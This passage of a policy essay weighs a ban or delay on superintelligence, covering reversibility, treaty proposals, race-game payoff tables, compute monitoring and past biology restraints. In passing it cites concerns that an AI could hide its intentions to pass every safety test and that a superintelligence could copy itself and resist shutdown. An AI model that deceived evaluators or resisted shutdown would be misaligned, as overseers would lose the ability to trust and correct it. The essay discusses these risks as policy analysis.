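*If Anyone Builds It* argues against a permanent ban. Eventually, researchers would probably find much cheaper ways to build AI, or somebody would get around the ban. Preventing this forever might also require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", which would restrict the free inquiry that the delay is meant to protect.

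The economic cost of a ban could also grow. According to *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, simple economic models predict that AI able to replace human labour would make economies grow at least ten times as fast. Stopping AI would then mean stopping nearly all growth, and proposing it now is like proposing to pause electricity in 1880. People who fear only superintelligence can reply that weaker AI would still provide much of this growth, but those who want people to lead discovery can't, because they would have to restrict much of the weaker AI too.

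A permanent ban would last only if each generation chose to keep it, and people in 2100 may prefer a machine's cures to making discoveries themselves.

### Whether a mistake can be undone

People who delay superintelligence can still build it later if they regret waiting, but they may not be able to stop it once it is built. Even if it switched itself off when told to, its discoveries would remain, and people could no longer be the first to make them. This is a reason to wait even for people who aren't sure how much human discovery matters.

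A delay is partly irreversible, since anyone who dies during it cannot benefit from its end. A long ban may also become hard to lift. In March 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, Germany shut its oldest reactors for what was supposed to be three months. They never restarted, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. A ban on superintelligence could also become hard to lift if it required proof of safety, because an AI that hid its intentions might pass every test, so regulators might never feel sure.

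But temporary restraints can also collapse early. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, and the Soviet Union started again in 1961.

Lifting a ban is still easier than getting rid of a hostile superintelligence, but the difference is smaller for a safe one. People could switch it off after a year and go back to the problems it hadn't solved, as long as they still had the skills. The argument from reversibility is therefore a good reason to put off the decision while people learn more about the machines, but a poor reason for a permanent ban, which would rule out one of the options that waiting is supposed to keep open.

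### A shared interest in not losing control

A ban needs countries that distrust one another to cooperate. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that they would have good reason to, since no country benefits from a machine that could overpower its security forces, even if it builds the machine itself. Lord Hunt, whom ControlAI supported, told the Lords that neither China nor Donald Trump's America has an interest in losing control of its infrastructure or its weapons.

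Des Browne, a former British Defence Secretary, makes the same case in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He points out that a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home first and then bring in other countries.

Supporters of a delay often cite earlier treaties. Hunt mentioned the Chemical Weapons Convention, which more than 98% of countries have ratified. Lord Clement-Jones mentioned the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Every country has ratified it, but this took until 2009, whereas he said that every country signed within two years of 1987. The protocol was easier to adopt because chemical companies could sell substitutes for the substances it banned. Narrow AI could replace only some of what a superintelligence would do.

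A country may do better by holding back if its rival does too, although critics of a ban often assume that racing is better whatever other countries do. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, gives an example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. In it, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country rushes and wins the race, 60% if its rival wins, and 10% if neither rushes.

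Carlsmith gives no values for the outcomes. To illustrate the choice, suppose a world led by your own country is worth 100 points, one led by the rival 50, one between the two 75, and extinction 0.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 67.5 | 20 |
| You rush | 50 | 35, with an even chance of being first |

Each country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival rushes or holds back. For both to hold back, they need to trust each other, but neither has to act against its own interest. If they hated each other enough to value a world led by the rival at less than about 11 points, each would rush even if the other held back.

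In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a fuller model that also includes the size of one country's lead and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build a superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both countries consider catastrophe bad enough, they pause without an agreement. If they consider it somewhat less bad, they may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. A leader may also pause while a desperate follower races. Countries that are nearly level and fear catastrophe less than defeat will both race. Pausing becomes more attractive when the prize for winning is smaller or when it is less certain that anyone can build a superintelligence.

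Roussel and colleagues, two of whom belong to the Future of Life Institute, admit that the conditions for a stable ban currently look limited, but they expect them to improve as people become more worried. In their model, governments act on how dangerous they believe superintelligence to be, so a government that doubts the danger will race even if the danger is real. For this reason, the economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that China has to become "properly scared" too.

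All these arguments fail if superintelligence is safe. Suppose the risk of extinction in Carlsmith's example were zero. A country whose rival held back would get 100 points by rushing and 75 by holding back. It would hold back only if it valued human-led discovery at more than 25 points, which is half the difference between leading the world and living under its rival. Few governments are likely to value it that highly. Advocates of human-led innovation can therefore rely on the shared interest only while superintelligence is dangerous. After that, they would have to persuade countries to keep the ban even though the main reason for it had gone.

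### What could break an agreement

Countries would first have to agree on what they were banning. The British minister Baroness Lloyd said that people still dispute what superintelligence means and whether anyone can achieve it, according to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggests instead targeting AI research that runs in a closed loop without people, which he considers easier to regulate than superintelligence or computing power. He thinks the need for human judgment between tasks is "essential for remaining in control". Such a rule would keep people involved in AI research, but not in chemistry or mathematics.

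Secret work is a harder problem. Lord Markham told the House of Lords that North Korea acquired nuclear weapons even though building them takes huge facilities that others can observe, and said that AI would be much easier to hide. Miotti argues that it is not easier to hide, at least for now. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines TSMC needs. AI data centres use as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images.

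But Miotti also warns that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. AI that does research would make monitoring harder still. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that, with such AI, one person in a garage might do work that once took a team of PhDs. Scher and colleagues aren't sure that anyone could monitor ordinary home computers, and think it would be wrong to do so anyway. A short ban might end before this became a serious problem, but a ban meant to preserve human discovery for generations would have to keep working long after it did.

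Rival countries may not join a delay. Baroness Neville-Jones called a moratorium "highly desirable" but did not think it possible while Trump was president. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) predicts that a Western ban would drive research to China, rogue states and criminals. Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. Markham feared a one-sided ban more than the dangers of Western AI. That objection applies to Browne's proposal that Britain go first, but not to a treaty that takes effect only once the leading countries have joined.

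If the leading countries joined an agreement, a few governments might end up controlling advanced AI. Carlsmith, who supports preparing to restrain AI, worries about this because an agreement that still allowed safety research would tend to limit that research to very few groups. Officials would decide who could work with the best systems and on what, which would be a serious loss for anyone who wants scientists to choose their own questions.

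Some people therefore want to build the means of enforcing a delay before deciding whether to use them. The head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Canadian legislators that the world lacks both the ability to verify a halt and the political will for one, and called for an "off-switch" that governments could use later (openparliament.ca). The American research organisation RAND similarly advises the United States to develop technology for verifying possible agreements, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*.

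### Whether speed is the right thing to argue about

Most of the debate about slowing down concerns whether AI will soon improve itself in an intelligence explosion. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, suggests that this is the wrong frame for discussing AI safety. He describes two camps. The technology writer Ramez Naam expects no explosion, because AI can still automate only short pieces of research and each improvement takes more resources than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, because machines can check their answers and practise thousands of times, so progress could be as sudden as in mathematics.

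Smith's doubt is justified for human discovery. AI took over much of the work of proving theorems in 2026, whether or not an intelligence explosion was near. Pacing also affects only when machines reach a given level. If AI would surpass biologists in four years, developing it at half the speed would give them eight. Advocates of human-led innovation care more about how capable AI is allowed to become than about how fast it gets there.

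### Three earlier restraints

Scientists and governments have held back biology several times, with very different results.

| Restraint | Duration | Compliance | Research nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 to February 1975 | No known violations | Resumed under safety rules |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975, with no end date | Large secret Soviet programme | Work on vaccines and diseases continued |
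| Limits on heritable human gene editing | Since the 1990s in some countries, mostly with no end date | One known breach, in China | Treatments that edit patients' own cells |

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They were worried about experiments such as those that might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or give them genes from tumour viruses. Seven months later, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for more dangerous work.

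The pause did little harm, but the rules that followed affected who made the next discovery and how, without preventing it. A Harvard team that wanted to put the natural human insulin gene into bacteria had to use a high-security laboratory in England, where its experiment failed. A Californian team built the gene from chemicals, faced much lighter rules, and succeeded in 1978. Diabetics could buy the insulin four years later.

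The Biological Weapons Convention shows that countries may break a treaty even when they share an interest in keeping it. Every country has reason to fear germs that could spread to its own people, and the Soviet Union helped to negotiate the treaty. But it then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop biological weapons. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The proposed AI agreements would have inspectors, which the convention lacked. The convention did little harm to medicine because it allows work on dangerous germs for peaceful purposes.

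Heritable editing changes an embryo's genes in ways its descendants can inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The limits have otherwise held fairly well, partly because few parents need the technique. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can instead have doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Researchers could also keep developing treatments that edit a patient's genes without passing the changes on to children. In 2023 Britain approved the first such treatment to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for two blood diseases.

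In all three cases, people could still pursue most new medicines, and slower research was a side effect that the rule-makers tried to keep small. A ban on superintelligence for safety could do the same by exempting narrow medical AI. This would be much harder under a ban meant to keep people in the lead, because it would have to hold back machines in the areas where they make discoveries faster than people do.
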